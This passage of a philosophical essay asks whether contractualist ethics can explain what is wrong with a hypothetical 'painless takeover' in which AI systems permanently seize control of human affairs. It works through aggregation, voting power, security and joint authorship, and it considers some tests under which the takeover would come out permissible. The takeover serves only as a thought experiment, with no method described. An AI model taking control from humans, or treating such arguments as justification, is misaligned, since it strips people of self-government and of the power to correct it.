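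*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, an undated draft paper, raises a doubt about any view on which small reasons sometimes add up and sometimes don't. Suppose a broadcast starts a few minutes late for a googol people (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) because a stage manager was chatting. Nobody's life is at risk, so no weightier claim prevents the small ones from adding up. If they do add up, the delay is a moral catastrophe, which it doesn't seem to be. This suggests that small losses never add up, whatever they are weighed against. The draft compares the importance of what happens to people with sprinting ability, an example of Taurek's. Usain Bolt is much faster than either of two ordinary runners, and it makes no sense to ask whether their abilities together exceed his.

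The intuition is not decisive, because a thousand deaths do seem far worse than one, as the draft acknowledges. But it suggests a test for the painless takeover. We can leave out anything that might weigh in its favour, such as new medicines, and ask how bad it is that 8 billion people each lose a very small amount of influence. If that loss is like the delayed broadcast, it should leave us fairly calm. Yet many people think the permanent end of human self-government would be a disaster. If they are right, and if small losses don't add up, then either each person loses more than it seems or the disaster does not consist of losses to individuals.

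### Weakening the restriction

Scanlon thinks his revision is compatible with the individualist restriction, properly understood. Martin Sjöberg takes a related position in *Counting on Contractualism*, a doctoral thesis he defended at Lund University in May 2026. He argues that most writers have assumed a strong individualist restriction when contractualists should adopt a weak one. One natural way to draw such a distinction is between Scanlon's two views. On a strong restriction, the reasons of different people never combine at any stage of the argument. On a weak one, only the ground for rejection has to belong to one person, and the reasons of many people can affect whether it is sufficient.

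Sjöberg argues that the weak restriction lets contractualists explain why we should save the larger of two groups from equal harms, and when numbers matter if the harms are unequal. He also applies it to risk, where contractualists disagree about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. He thinks his account favours judging by what happens, because contractualists can then treat risky and certain harms with the same tools. He denies that a weaker restriction leaves contractualists with less of an explanation of right and wrong.

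Bourguignon (2025) is less optimistic in *On being justifiable to others*, her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. In a chapter on cases where numbers seem to matter for some harms but not for others, she and her co-authors argue that the restriction prevents contractualists from reaching plausible results. They advise contractualists to be cautious about appealing to it, and say that they might even want to abandon it. Bourguignon still accepts the ideal of being justifiable to others, but questions whether the restriction is the right way to honour it. In the first half of the thesis, she defends a form of contractualism that applies directly to acts instead of to principles, on the ground that it best fulfils that ideal.

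### Eight billion objections and a thousand cures

To see how these changes affect the takeover, suppose that each of 8 billion people has a small objection to it, and that 1,000 people have a moderate chronic illness, such as painful arthritis, that only AI systems in permanent control would cure. Let each objection have an illustrative weight of 1 and each illness a weight of 10,000. If we simply added the weights, the objections would total 8 billion and the illnesses 10 million, so the takeover would be wrong.

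Under the bilateral test, the takeover is permissible. Ana, one of the 8 billion, wants to reject a principle that allows it, but her reason has a weight of 1 and the strongest opposing reason has a weight of 10,000. Any one of the patients can reject a principle that forbids the takeover, because no one on the other side has nearly as much at stake. The result would be the same however many people objected, and with one patient instead of a thousand. Ana's complaint could succeed only if nobody had a stronger reason to want the takeover.

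Under Scanlon's revision, Ana can reject the principle if 10,000 small losses can counterbalance one illness. She now has to consider all 1,000 patients, whose reasons against her add up to 10 million instead of 10,000. But the other objectors are in the position of Wendy's companions on the rock, because they too avoid a small loss if Ana's rejection succeeds. Their avoided losses count in favor of her rejection, and it takes 10 million of these objectors to counterbalance all the patients. Nothing is then left to outweigh Ana's own small reason.

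The patients' position changes too. Ben, who has the illness, can no longer reject a principle that forbids the takeover. The other 999 patients are on his side, but together they offset fewer than 10 million of the small losses, so he still has to consider almost 8 billion.

Scanlon works out his argument only for equal harms and says that extending it would require an equivalence of this kind. The result therefore depends on how many small losses it takes to counterbalance one case of the illness, which nobody knows. The objectors prevail if the number is below about 8 million. If it were 10 million, the other objectors could counterbalance only about 800 of the patients, and Ana's complaint would fail against any one of the remaining 200.

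It also depends on whether the small losses are relevant. If they are not, the other objectors drop out of the argument, and Ana loses as she did before. Relevance depends partly on what is being decided, and a person's say bears more on who should rule than a football match bears on freeing Jones. So a tiny loss of influence may be relevant even if it seems too slight to count against years of pain. Suppose a government could obtain the same cure for 1,000 citizens by abolishing elections for ever. Few people would think the patients' need cancels everyone else's claim to vote, the way Jones's pain cancels the viewers' claim to their match. That might be because small losses of influence are relevant and there are very many of them, or because losing one's vote for ever is not a small loss.

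Even when Ana wins, her complaint is no larger than before, because the other objectors have only removed the obstacles to it. The takeover wrongs her and each of the others slightly, and it wrongs no one gravely. So the revised view, unlike the bilateral test, may allow a contractualist to say that the takeover is wrong despite the cures. But it doesn't allow the contractualist to say that anyone has suffered a serious wrong, unless some individual has a stronger complaint than we have supposed.

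If we change the example so that only humanity as a group has an objection, the bilateral test has no complaint to compare with the patients' reasons. The same is true of the revised test, because a group's reason can't be anybody's ground for rejecting the principle, and it can't reduce the cost of rejection, since Scanlon measures that cost by individuals' personal reasons. If the cures were also removed, leaving no reasons on the other side, even Ana's small complaint would be enough to reject the principle, but humanity's complaint still would not be, however serious it was.

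The individualist restriction still allows principles that mention groups. Zhang separates the reasons for accepting a principle from what the principle tells people to do, and notes that an individualist restricts only the reasons. Individuals may have strong personal reasons to want rescuers to follow a rule that counts numbers, even though no one may use the numbers to argue for the rule. Similarly, contractualists could accept a principle that forbids anyone to end humanity's self-government if enough depends on self-government for particular people, for example because it gives them a form of security. They could not accept the principle on the ground that humanity has a right to self-government that matters to no particular person's life.

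## The complaint as a share of control or a lost protection

The simplest way to turn humanity's loss into individual complaints is to divide it up. If humanity's control over its future is just the sum of its members' shares, then in the painless takeover each person complains of losing her own share, and humanity as a whole has no complaint beyond those 8 billion.

### Rousseau's ten-thousandth

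In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau considers a state of ten thousand citizens. Together they make the laws, as a body he calls the Sovereign, and individually each is a subject who has to obey them. Each citizen therefore has one ten-thousandth of the law-making power but is "wholly under its control". If the population grows to a hundred thousand, the laws bind him exactly as before, but his vote has a tenth of the influence on them. Rousseau concludes that the larger the state, the less the liberty.

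Rousseau would probably have resisted the idea that the Sovereign is only a sum of such fractions, since he says we can consider it only "collectively and as a body". He also warns that his numbers are an illustration and that moral quantities do not allow geometrical accuracy. The fraction is still a natural place to start. An equal share of control among 8 billion people is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of a year is about four thousandths of a second.

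If the strength of the complaint depends on the size of the share lost, population growth should give some people as strong a complaint as the takeover would. Someone alive in the mid-1970s, when there were about 4 billion people, had an equal share of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. She had lost half of it by the time the population doubled, and the takeover would now take the other half. Yet the people born in between have not wronged her. One could reasonably answer that the newcomers left her with as much say as anybody else, whereas the takeover would leave her with none. But on that answer, her complaint no longer depends on the size of what she lost.

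People's actual shares of control are also very unequal. If people could complain in proportion to their losses, an autocrat might have the strongest objection to the takeover, while his political prisoners would have almost none. We can avoid this by letting everyone complain about losing the equal share they ought to have had. But a prisoner already has that complaint against the autocrat, and it still concerns only an eight-billionth of control.

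### One vote among 8 billion

Equal division gives the size of a person's share but not what she can do with it. If humanity settled some large question by a single vote between two options, we could measure a person's control by the chance that her vote decides the result, which happens when everyone else splits exactly evenly.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Voting* (2012) considers an odd number of voters, N, all but one of whom toss a fair coin. The remaining voter decides the result when the other 2m voters split evenly. The chance of this is the number of ways of choosing m people out of 2m, divided by 2 to the power of 2m. Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials, reduces this to about 1/√(πm), or about √(2/(πN)). A member of an assembly of 101 would decide about 8 per cent of its votes. With 8 billion voters, the chance is about 1 in 112,000.

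This chance of being decisive cannot be a way of dividing up humanity's control, although it is some 71,000 times larger than an equal share and so may seem to give people a better complaint. The chances of all 8 billion people add up to about 71,000 instead of one. With three voters, each decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so their chances add up to one and a half. Whenever the result is two to one, both voters on the winning side are decisive, because either could have reversed it by switching. If 8 billion people voted and the majority was a single vote, about 4 billion of them would each have been decisive.

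The figure also depends on the coins being fair. Most published estimates treat voters as weighted coins, according to *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, which would still make for a fairly close election, the chance of a tie among 2m voters is multiplied by 0.9996 to the power of m, where 0.9996 is 4 × 0.51 × 0.49. In the assembly of 101, a member's chance of deciding falls only from 8.0 to 7.8 per cent. With 8 billion voters, the chance becomes 1 in a number with about 695,000 digits.

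Humanity has complete control over this vote, because whatever most people choose will happen. If each person's share of control were their chance of deciding the vote, humanity would have practically no control. Those chances add up to 71,000 when the coins are fair and almost nothing when they lean slightly, but humanity's control over the result is the same in both cases.

Real voters do not behave like coin flips with known odds. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the fair-coin assumption against American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. They found that the chance of casting a deciding vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, rather than 1/√n. *Casting the Decisive Vote*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts theoretical estimates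 for an American presidential election, as low as 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹, with a detailed statistical model that gave an average voter a 1 in 60 million chance of changing the result in 2008, when about 130 million people voted.

The answer might be close to an equal share. If we treat every level of support from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then every possible count of the other people's votes, from 0 to N − 1, is equally likely too, so the chance of an exact tie is 1 in N. The shares then add up to one, as the reduction requires, but only because we know nothing about the voters. If we then learn from a poll that opinion leans 51 to 49, everyone's share falls to almost nothing, though nobody has lost any power.

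Perhaps we should count more than one vote, since Scanlon lets small effects add up when they all fall on the same person. Suppose humanity makes 1,000 large decisions in a person's lifetime, or about one a month for 83 years. Her equal shares of those decisions add up to one eight-millionth of a single decision. If everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin, she has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of ever casting a deciding vote. If opinion leans even slightly to one side on each question, her chance is practically zero.

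The decisions might be so important that even a tiny chance of settling one is valuable. *Casting the Decisive Vote* points out that the total benefit of a good result also grows with the number of people. If the better option is worth 100 dollars to each of 8 billion people, a 1 in 8 billion chance of bringing it about is worth 100 dollars in expectation. That may be a good reason to vote, but nearly all of the 100 dollars would go to other people. It is therefore not a personal reason, and the voter can't offer it as her complaint about losing her vote.

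### What influence is worth to the person who has it

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny made a more general case in "Rule Over None I" (2014), where he asks what could justify democracy. One candidate is each person's interest in influence, which she has when her choices affect what the state does. Kolodny distinguishes this from an interest in correspondence, which she has when the state does what she would choose, whether or not her choice has any effect. Someone who agrees with everything a king does has correspondence without influence. The AI systems in the painless takeover could even give the majority correspondence if they predicted how humanity would vote on each question and acted on the prediction without holding the vote.

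Kolodny argues that an interest in influence cannot justify democracy. Democracy gives each citizen hardly any influence, so it would be strange if its purpose were to provide it. Someone who wants to make a difference to the world will usually do better by bringing up a child or running a choir. The interest also doesn't explain why people should have equal influence. If influence is good for whoever has it, each person has a reason to want as much as possible. On the 1/n rule, taking the vote away from half the citizens would double the influence of the rest and leave the total unchanged. People who object to this must care about something besides the amount of influence, and Kolodny thinks democracy matters for equality between persons.

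His question differs slightly from the one about the takeover. An interest too weak to justify an institution might still justify rejecting a principle that nobody has much reason to defend. But then the wrong would be as slight as the interest, and in Scanlon's revised theory other people's similar losses can only help a person's complaint succeed, not make it more serious.

*An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy* suggests how an individual's claim could be larger even if her influence is not. It holds that people have two sorts of claim to autonomy, first-order claims to act without interference and second-order claims to authority over the social context in which they choose. Someone triggers a person's second-order claim by directing her will through the context of her choice, or by changing the nature of her responsibility for what she does. A law that makes collecting rainwater an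 offence would seem to do both to a farmer. Where people continually do this to each other through shared institutions, each is equally entitled to authority over those institutions. AI systems that decided the large questions would shape the context of everyone's choices, so each person might have a second-order claim against them even if all her private liberties were intact.

This claim belongs to an individual, and its strength does not depend on her chance of deciding a vote. But if the farmer's complaint is that other people are directing her will, it isn't clear how democracy answers it by giving her an equal share of authority over the law when that share is one eight-billionth. She may vote against the law, lose, and still have to leave the rainwater alone. Equal authority may be the most that anyone could demand without taking somebody else's, but even if that division is fair,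 by this measure it does each person very little good.

### Who authorises what the people decide

Suppose thirty patients on a hospital ward vote on whether one of them should have an operation. That patient votes against it and loses. The surgeon cannot tell her that she has consented, and pointing out that her vote counted as much as anyone else's would not help his case. Even if she had voted with the majority, the decision would have been the ward's, since she would have had the operation whichever way she voted.

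Democratic government raises the same problem, known as the puzzle of democratic authorisation. Many people think that rulers may use force against someone only if she has in some way authorised them to. Since rulers use force against individuals, it seems that individuals must authorise it. But only the people as a whole controls who rules. No citizen can appoint a government by herself or withdraw its authority when she changes her mind. Rousseau's two positions have the same structure, because the citizen is an individual when he obeys the law and only part of a body when he makes it.

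This is a problem for describing the takeover as the loss of individual shares in authorising humanity's rulers. If the authorisation that matters has to come from each individual, hardly anyone had given it before the takeover, and the AI systems took nothing away. If it can come from the people as a whole, the takeover did end it, but then the loss seems to be the people's, and we still have to ask whether it reduces to individual complaints. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, try to close this gap between individual and collective authorisation with the idea of joint authorship, on which citizens do more than each have a say.

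### The protection of the whole

All of these measures assume that a person benefits from humanity's control only through her own small share of it. But if ten thousand people live behind a sea wall that they paid for in equal shares, and somebody knocks it down, each of them can complain that she has lost the protection of the whole wall, not just her share of the bricks. The wall protected her no less because it also protected thousands of her neighbours.

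Humanity's control over its affairs may protect people in much the same way. Rousseau describes government as a commission, which the people can limit, modify or take back as they please, and says that giving this power away would be incompatible with the nature of the social body. No citizen can take the commission back alone, but each is safer because citizens can do it together, and because rulers who know this have a reason to treat them decently. In the painless takeover, everyone lives under a power that nobody can check or remove. Each person can complain that she will be exposed to that power for the rest of her life, and this complaint does not weaken as the population grows.

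Scanlon already accepts this sort of complaint. He borrows the word "security" from Mill, who thought it an especially important form of utility, and describes it as something everyone has particularly strong reason to want. For Scanlon, someone has security when she is justified in believing that others accept principles against harming or intruding on her, so a person who happens never to be harmed may still lack it. Mill complained that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, overlooked security because he judged an act only by its consequences, or by those of similar acts. Scanlon thinks Parfit makes the same mistake when he interprets contractualism.

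This matters for the painless takeover because the people in the story cannot rely on our stipulation that it will stay painless. They can see that the AI systems have treated them well so far, and that no one could do anything if this changed.

Scanlon's treatment of promises suggests that some of the insecurity would begin before any takeover. He argues that people could reasonably reject a principle that lets a promise lapse whenever breaking it would help some third party more than keeping it would help the person it was made to, because such a principle would make promises worthless. Similarly, if agents were free to end human control whenever the benefits seemed large enough, nobody could be confident of keeping that control.

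Insecurity also weakens some people's reason to want AI rule for the cures it might bring. Parfit, who devised the case of the man with the organ, argued that contractualism would require the man, Grey, to give it to White, who would gain more years of life from it. Scanlon replies that White could not count on keeping the organ under such a requirement either, since he would have to give it up as soon as someone else would benefit more. This insecurity undermines the benefit for which White wanted the requirement. A woman whose disease only the AI systems can treat is in a similar position if she needs a dose every month, because nobody could make the systems keep supplying it. If a single dose would cure her permanently, this insecurity does not weaken her reason to want the takeover.

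The strength of the security complaint depends on how likely the rulers are to turn on people. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, or about 1 in 13 over an 80-year life. In the earlier example, where Ana objected to a takeover that would cure the chronically ill, each illness had a weight of 10,000 and her lost influence a weight of 1. If living under hostile rulers whom nobody could remove had a weight of 200,000, a 1 in 13 chance of it would have a weight of about 15,000. Ana could then reject the principle even under the strict one-against-one test. These numbers are made up, and contractualists disagree about whether to discount a harm by its probability in this way. But they show that an individual's complaint can be serious even when it isn't added to other people's.

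But her complaint has to be about the extra risk, and human rule is dangerous too. Governments have murdered millions of their own people. A member of a hated minority may be less safe among neighbours who can outvote her than under AI systems that treat everyone alike, and if so, she has a security reason to want the takeover. On the other hand, human tyrants grow old, their soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, and later generations have often got rid of the regimes that oppressed their grandparents. None of this would be true of the AI systems, so if they went wrong, nobody could put it right. Whether even a small chance of that outweighs the ordinary dangers of human government depends on facts about the AI systems that we don't have.

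Some people might be willing to accept the risk in exchange for large benefits, but Scanlon's discussion of organs suggests that their willingness would not justify imposing it on others. A person might reasonably give up secure possession of her organs in return for the right to demand one when she needs it, or she might just as reasonably refuse. If so, a principle imposing the exchange on everyone would take away a choice that people have reason to make for themselves. Control over civilisation differs because nobody can keep it for herself while her neighbours hand it over, so whatever happens, some people will live under an arrangement they had good reason to refuse. But a ban on the takeover closes off less, because humanity could still hand over control later, whereas the takeover cannot be undone.

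Individuals can also object on grounds of security when humanity loses control gradually, through many small handovers. Scanlon now thinks that many wrongs involving tiny effects depend on conventions. Someone who breaks an established rule against releasing ozone-depleting chemicals acts wrongly because people need the rule, though his own emissions make almost no difference. Where people need such a rule but have not yet made one, Scanlon thinks they should do more than behave well in private. They should make at least some effort to establish it, for example by saying publicly that they think it necessary and are willing to comply. On this view, anyone whose security is declining could object to a principle that lets firms go on automating without doing anything to help establish limits.

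### Rulers whom nobody needs to fear

To see how much of the loss this complaint explains, we can suppose that the new rulers are perfectly reliable. They will never harm anyone or interfere in anyone's private life, and nothing will ever cause them to change. If people do not know this, their complaint is as strong as before, because they still lack justified confidence. Watching the rulers behave well for a century would help only to a degree, since rulers who intended to change course later could have the same record.

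Now suppose that people do know it, perhaps because somebody has proved that the systems can never turn against them and anyone can check the proof. People would then have better security than any constitution has given its citizens, and the complaint about exposure to unchecked power would disappear.

A defender of Pettit's republican view of freedom may say that people are still unfree because the AI systems could interfere with them if they chose. It is unclear what "could" means here when there is a proof that the systems never will. Even if people do lack freedom in this sense, a contractualist would have to explain how that affects a person's life, and could no longer appeal to danger or worry.

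Scanlon describes another benefit of living among people who accept protective principles. They regard parts of one's life as off limits to them, which gives one a desirable status. The reliable rulers may not provide this status. If they leave people alone because of how someone built them, and not because they accept that people have a claim to be left alone, their good behaviour may not amount to respect. But Scanlon treats the status as part of what makes morality attractive, not as a ground for rejecting a principle. Besides, AI systems that could understand and respond to moral reasons might respect people and still make all the large decisions for them.

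If self-government matters only as protection, as the security complaint assumes, no one has reason to miss it once something else protects them better. Some people may be happy to think of self-government this way, and for them the reliable takeover leaves nothing to complain about. But if the rulers of the well-run colony had been able to prove to their subjects that they would always govern well, many people would think the subjects still had a reason to want independence. If each subject had that reason personally, it could not have been fear of what the rulers might do, and it is unlikely to have been the loss of a tiny chance of deciding an election. It would have to concern what she and the other subjects could have done together.

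## The complaint as lost joint authorship

The subjects of a well-run colony might want independence so that they can take part in government, and Stilz's comparison of theories of decolonisation helps to explain why. The instrumentalist theory, which appeals only to unjust government, explains the case against the Congo Free State, where King Leopold's officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber, and where up to half the inhabitants died. But from the late nineteenth century reformers campaigned against forced labour, and after the First World War the powers that ran League of Nations mandates had to report to a commission every year. The reformers wanted to improve colonial rule without questioning it. Stilz thinks the instrumentalist theory misses what was wrong with that aim, because it treats people only as "takers" of their institutions, who benefit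 or suffer from them, and overlooks their interest in making them.

On the democratic theory, colonised peoples had a claim to independence because they had no political representation. By itself, this theory would have let an empire keep its colonies by giving every subject a vote in the imperial parliament. Stilz says the theory recognises people as makers but takes too narrow a view of what makers want. On her associative theory, people have a claim to be partners in institutions they could reasonably affirm. An institution is valuable to someone partly because she created it with others and sees it as reflecting a project they share.

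Stilz also rejects the simpler view that decolonisation was justified because it undid a conquest. Nearly every state began partly in conquest, and nobody thinks France must give up Normandy. The problem with colonialism was the continuing rule. By the same reasoning, AI rule would not become acceptable just because the systems had acquired their power lawfully.

The associative theory combines affirming one's institutions with having helped to make them. A few decades after the painless takeover, people might affirm AI rule as sincerely as most Danes affirm their constitution, so they could no longer complain that their institutions were alien to them. But they would still have had no part in making those institutions. Any complaint these contented people have must rest on that, so we need to know how one person among millions can have a part worth losing.

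### How someone can author what she did not decide

Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity has written an algorithm that takes in a society's circumstances and produces perfectly just laws. If the citizens replaced their legislature with it, nobody would have power over anybody else. Nor would the algorithm coerce them, since Lovett and Zuehl think that only an agent can coerce. If self-government mattered only as protection against domination or coercion, the citizens would lose nothing, but Lovett and Zuehl think they would lose a kind of autonomy. By contrast, Kolodny, who denies that an interest in influence can justify democracy, thinks that even a rigid constitution that ties the living to the decisions of the dead is bad only if it has bad effects.

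Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Lovett and Zuehl understand autonomy as the authorship of one's own life. It is better to choose one's husband than to get him from a lottery, even if the lottery would have picked just as well. The obvious objection to extending this idea to politics is that a person decides whom she marries but only has a say in who governs. One version of the objection is that her vote causes nothing, because the result would have been the same without it. Lovett and Zuehl reply that something can help to cause an event without being necessary for it. If three people push a car that two could have moved, each of the three helps to move it.

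The harder version is that a person seems to need control over her career to be its author, and no citizen controls the state. Lovett and Zuehl accept that this defeats any theory on which citizens author laws in the way they author careers. Citizens intend different things, and the state can't carry out all their intentions at once.

Their solution is that people can also hold an intention together. Suppose two people who share a house decide to paint it blue. On an account that Lovett and Zuehl adapt from the philosopher Michael Bratman, the two have a joint intention if each aims for them to paint it together, each plans to do part of the work, and their plans fit together, for example with one painting the front and back and the other the sides. Each must also be ready to do her part if she thinks the other will do hers. Perhaps neither would have wanted to paint the house alone. When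 they finish, the colour expresses an intention they hold together, so each is one of its authors even though neither controlled the result.

Lovett and Zuehl suggest that the same could be true of a law. Suppose that by 1932 many American voters aimed to create Social Security together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt to do so, and were ready to vote for him as long as enough others would. If this led to its creation in 1935, those voters were its joint authors. The example depends on the voters having these aims, and many real voters probably had vaguer ones.

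Getting what one wants is not enough to make one an author. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that results would express a group's intentions if a third party constantly arranged the world to make those intentions come true. They reject legislatures chosen by lot for a similar reason. Their members might pass exactly the laws that better-informed citizens would have supported, but most citizens' actual intentions would have no effect. AI systems that predicted how humanity would vote and acted on the prediction would fail in the same way.

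Joint authors also need decent alternatives they could have coordinated on. The American privates who helped liberate France presumably shared their generals' aim, but they could not have agreed among themselves to liberate Belgium instead, because the army would have punished anyone who tried to organise it. So Lovett and Zuehl do not count these soldiers as ruling themselves.

Although joint authorship needs a group, each author enjoys it personally. Lovett and Zuehl reject the idea that citizens form a single agent, The People, with a will of its own, because it is mysterious how that agent's autonomy would be good for any particular citizen. On their account, the relevant intentions belong to individuals, though nobody could have them alone. A single person can therefore complain about the end of something collective, as contractualism requires.

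### Why the loss does not shrink with numbers

When control is divided among 8 billion people, each has almost none to lose. A critic could say the same about authorship, since one vote among 300 million seems to make a person barely an author of national policy. Lovett and Zuehl reply that this assumes the "individual proportionality premise", that a person is the author of a policy only to the extent that she individually influenced it. On that premise, a citizen of Iceland (population about 400,000) would govern herself some 850 times as much as a citizen of the United States (about 340 million). This is hard to believe, though Rousseau might have accepted something like it.

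Lovett and Zuehl think a person's authorship of a policy depends on how much the joint intention contributed to it. Sharing an intention with millions of people doesn't weaken it, and it usually has an effect only because so many people share it. A joint intention consists of individual ones, so each person must have some influence of her own, just as every atom in a thrown brick contributes a little to breaking the window. But above that minimum, her authorship does not depend on the size of her contribution.

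This view might seem to imply that a woman would lose no autonomy if the whole country voted on whom she should marry, since she would jointly author the result. Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often be on the losing side. Even when she won, her authorship would be fragile, because she would have lost it had she preferred somebody else.

They have not shown that numbers make no difference. Two people who write a novel together seem to be its authors more fully than ten thousand people who contribute a few words each. Perhaps each member's authorship diminishes as a group grows, though more slowly than their influence does. The complaint about the takeover could survive some loss of authorship, as long as being one of several million authors is still worth a good deal.

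The view also has an awkward consequence. If AI systems let every human vote but kept 99.99 per cent of the votes for themselves, humans would seem to be joint authors of what the systems did whenever they shared the systems' aims. Lovett and Zuehl accept something similar when they say that John Stuart Mill's scheme of extra votes for educated people violates equality but is compatible with joint authorship. Lovett and Zuehl could reply that the humans, like the privates, could not have brought about anything else. But a small minority in a democracy cannot do so either, unless it persuades others to join it.

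### Whether only a group could have the claim

Self-government looks like a participatory good, one that a person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. The legal theorist Denise Réaume argues that only groups can have rights to such goods. If she is right, an individual may have no complaint about the loss of joint authorship, however much it matters to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Réaume contrasts participatory goods with ordinary public goods such as clean air. Nobody can clean the air for just one resident of a city, but clean air would benefit each resident just as much if it benefited nobody else. The conviviality of a party is a participatory good because guests can enjoy it only together, and they produce it by enjoying it.

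*Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005) reconstructs two arguments from this fact to Réaume's conclusion. Both rest on the premise that if one person had a right to a participatory good, other people would have a duty to take part in it with her. The moral argument is that nothing could justify imposing such a duty, for example a duty on someone's neighbours to speak her native language with her. The other argument is that these goods exist only if people take part voluntarily, and nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily.

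Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, thinks that something I cannot enjoy alone may still be good for me as an individual. A party's conviviality, for example, is good for the guests and not for the party. He therefore rejects the suggestion, with which some versions of the argument begin, that a shared good does not really benefit individuals. He finds this mistake in both Réaume and Jeremy Waldron. He nevertheless thinks that individuals generally shouldn't have rights to such goods, because other people would then have a duty to share those individuals' values.

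Morauta replies with the example of Stephen, a trumpeter in a jazz trio. Stephen is exhausted and would have to play a borrowed instrument, and he turns up for a session only because he has obligations to the other players. The trio improvises as well as ever. So at least one participatory good can still be produced when someone takes part out of duty, and another member of the trio could have had a right that Stephen play. The right-holder's interest also doesn't have to justify the duty by itself. For example, a parent caring for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support from the government partly because the support is good for the child.

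Morauta accepts that people rarely have what he calls an actualization right, which is a right that the shared activity take place. Much more often, they have a conditional right, which is a right to take part if enough other people choose to. John's right to marry, for example, is roughly a right to marry if somebody else is willing, and it does not oblige anyone to marry him.

A person who objects to the takeover needs only a claim of this conditional kind. Her complaint is that the AI systems will stop her and her neighbours from governing together even if they want to. She doesn't demand that her neighbours vote or go to meetings. Réaume might agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Réaume's argument concerns the right to the participatory good itself, whereas the right not to be prevented from taking part normally belongs to an individual.

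The encyclopedia also gives a reason not to make such a claim any stronger. If one man alone had a right that his nation govern itself, his fellow nationals would have to live in a self-governing nation because he was entitled to it, which would give him a right over their lives that they lacked. The example shows that a person can have a real interest in a shared good without being entitled by herself to make everyone else provide it. A conditional claim stays within this limit. If hardly anybody wanted to govern, her claim would secure nothing for the time being, but she could still object to a permanent takeover because it would also exclude people who wanted to govern later.

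### The argument in full

We can now state the complaint as an argument with five premises.

1. Being a joint author of the life one shares with others is valuable to each person.
2. People now have this joint authorship.
3. The painless takeover ends it for each of them.
4. What each person loses does not become negligible because there are many authors.
5. The loss is weighty enough for a person to reject any principle that permits the takeover.

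If all five premises are true, each person has a serious complaint of her own, and a contractualist can explain what is wrong with the takeover without appealing to a complaint held by humanity as a whole. We have already seen an argument for the claim about numbers. The other premises face difficulties, and the most pressing is that many people do not seem to have what the takeover would take from them.

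### Outvoted and uninformed citizens

On Lovett and Zuehl's account, someone who voted against a law and lost is not one of its authors. They accept that political losers enjoy less self-government than winners, but deny that losers enjoy none. Policy accumulates, so a voter who lost the last election may live mostly under laws she helped to bring about in earlier ones. People who disagree about details can also agree about something larger. Two British voters may differ over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service, yet both may be authors of its existence. Losers may even be authors of the procedure that defeated them, though Lovett and Zuehl say this falls far short of authoring the decisions themselves.

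These replies do not help members of a persistent minority, who have always lost on the questions they care about. The complaint is therefore weakest for them and strongest for people who have usually got their way, which is odd for an objection that everyone is supposed to have.

Even voters on the winning side may have little authorship of policy. *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (Lovett 2020) draws on decades of surveys in which people do badly on basic political questions. In 1954, fewer than half of Americans could name a single branch of their government. During the 2000 presidential campaign, about 70 per cent of the public supported letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. After George W. Bush and Al Gore argued about the proposal in a televised debate, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned that he opposed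 it came to oppose it too. If voters adopt their politicians' aims, the resulting policies may not express the voters' own intentions.

Lovett thinks this picture is close to the truth, though other scholars have often disputed it, and he concludes that if so, citizens have little hope of democratic autonomy. In their joint paper, Lovett and Zuehl add that we might still owe people the chance of it, just as parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions even when the children's aims are not authentically their own. But this is a claim to an opportunity, and premise 2 says that people already have the authorship itself.

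### What anyone would have reason to want

Subjects of autocracies have even less to lose. Lovett and Zuehl say that Saddam Hussein alone authored Iraq's invasion of Iran, and that people outside the Chinese Communist Party are not joint authors of its Belt and Road Initiative. The ruler's popularity makes little difference if his subjects could not easily remove him. Some citizens of democracies are in a similar position by choice. Someone who finds politics tedious and has never voted is already missing out on democratic autonomy, as Lovett and Zuehl acknowledge, so she cannot complain that the takeover deprives her of it.

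A contractualist can reply that the reasons that count are generic. A woman who does not want to marry can still reject a principle that lets officials forbid her from marrying, because anyone in her position has reason to want the choice. Likewise, the outvoted, the uninformed, the bored and the oppressed may all have reason to want the chance of joint authorship, even if they lack it now or would not use it.

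On this view, everyone can complain of losing the opportunity to become a joint author with others who are willing. A claim to that opportunity fits Morauta's conditional rights better than a claim to authorship does. The opportunity may be worth less than authorship, especially to people with little prospect of using it, but a Danish voter and a political prisoner could both object to losing it.

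A critic may doubt that everyone has this reason, since we don't suppose that all people have a strong generic reason to want the chance to sing in a choir. But a person who dislikes choirs can ignore them, whereas nobody can avoid the effects of decisions about the planet's future. The critic could reply that this only gives everyone a reason to want the decisions to be good. To answer that, we have to rely on cases such as the legislative algorithm. A reader who thinks the citizens lose nothing by adopting it will probably think that disenfranchised people lose nothing either, and I know of no argument that would compel her to change her mind.

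The appeal to generic reasons may also support a complaint by people born under AI rule, who cannot object that the takeover made them worse off. If any person can demand the chance of joint authorship, these people may object to being denied it however good their lives are.

### The missing worldwide intention

Even if every state were a flourishing democracy, humanity as a whole might still have no joint intentions. To meet the three conditions that the house painters met, most of the world's people would have to aim at doing something together, have compatible plans for contributing, and respond to one another's readiness to take part. It is hard to think of anything they intend in this way.

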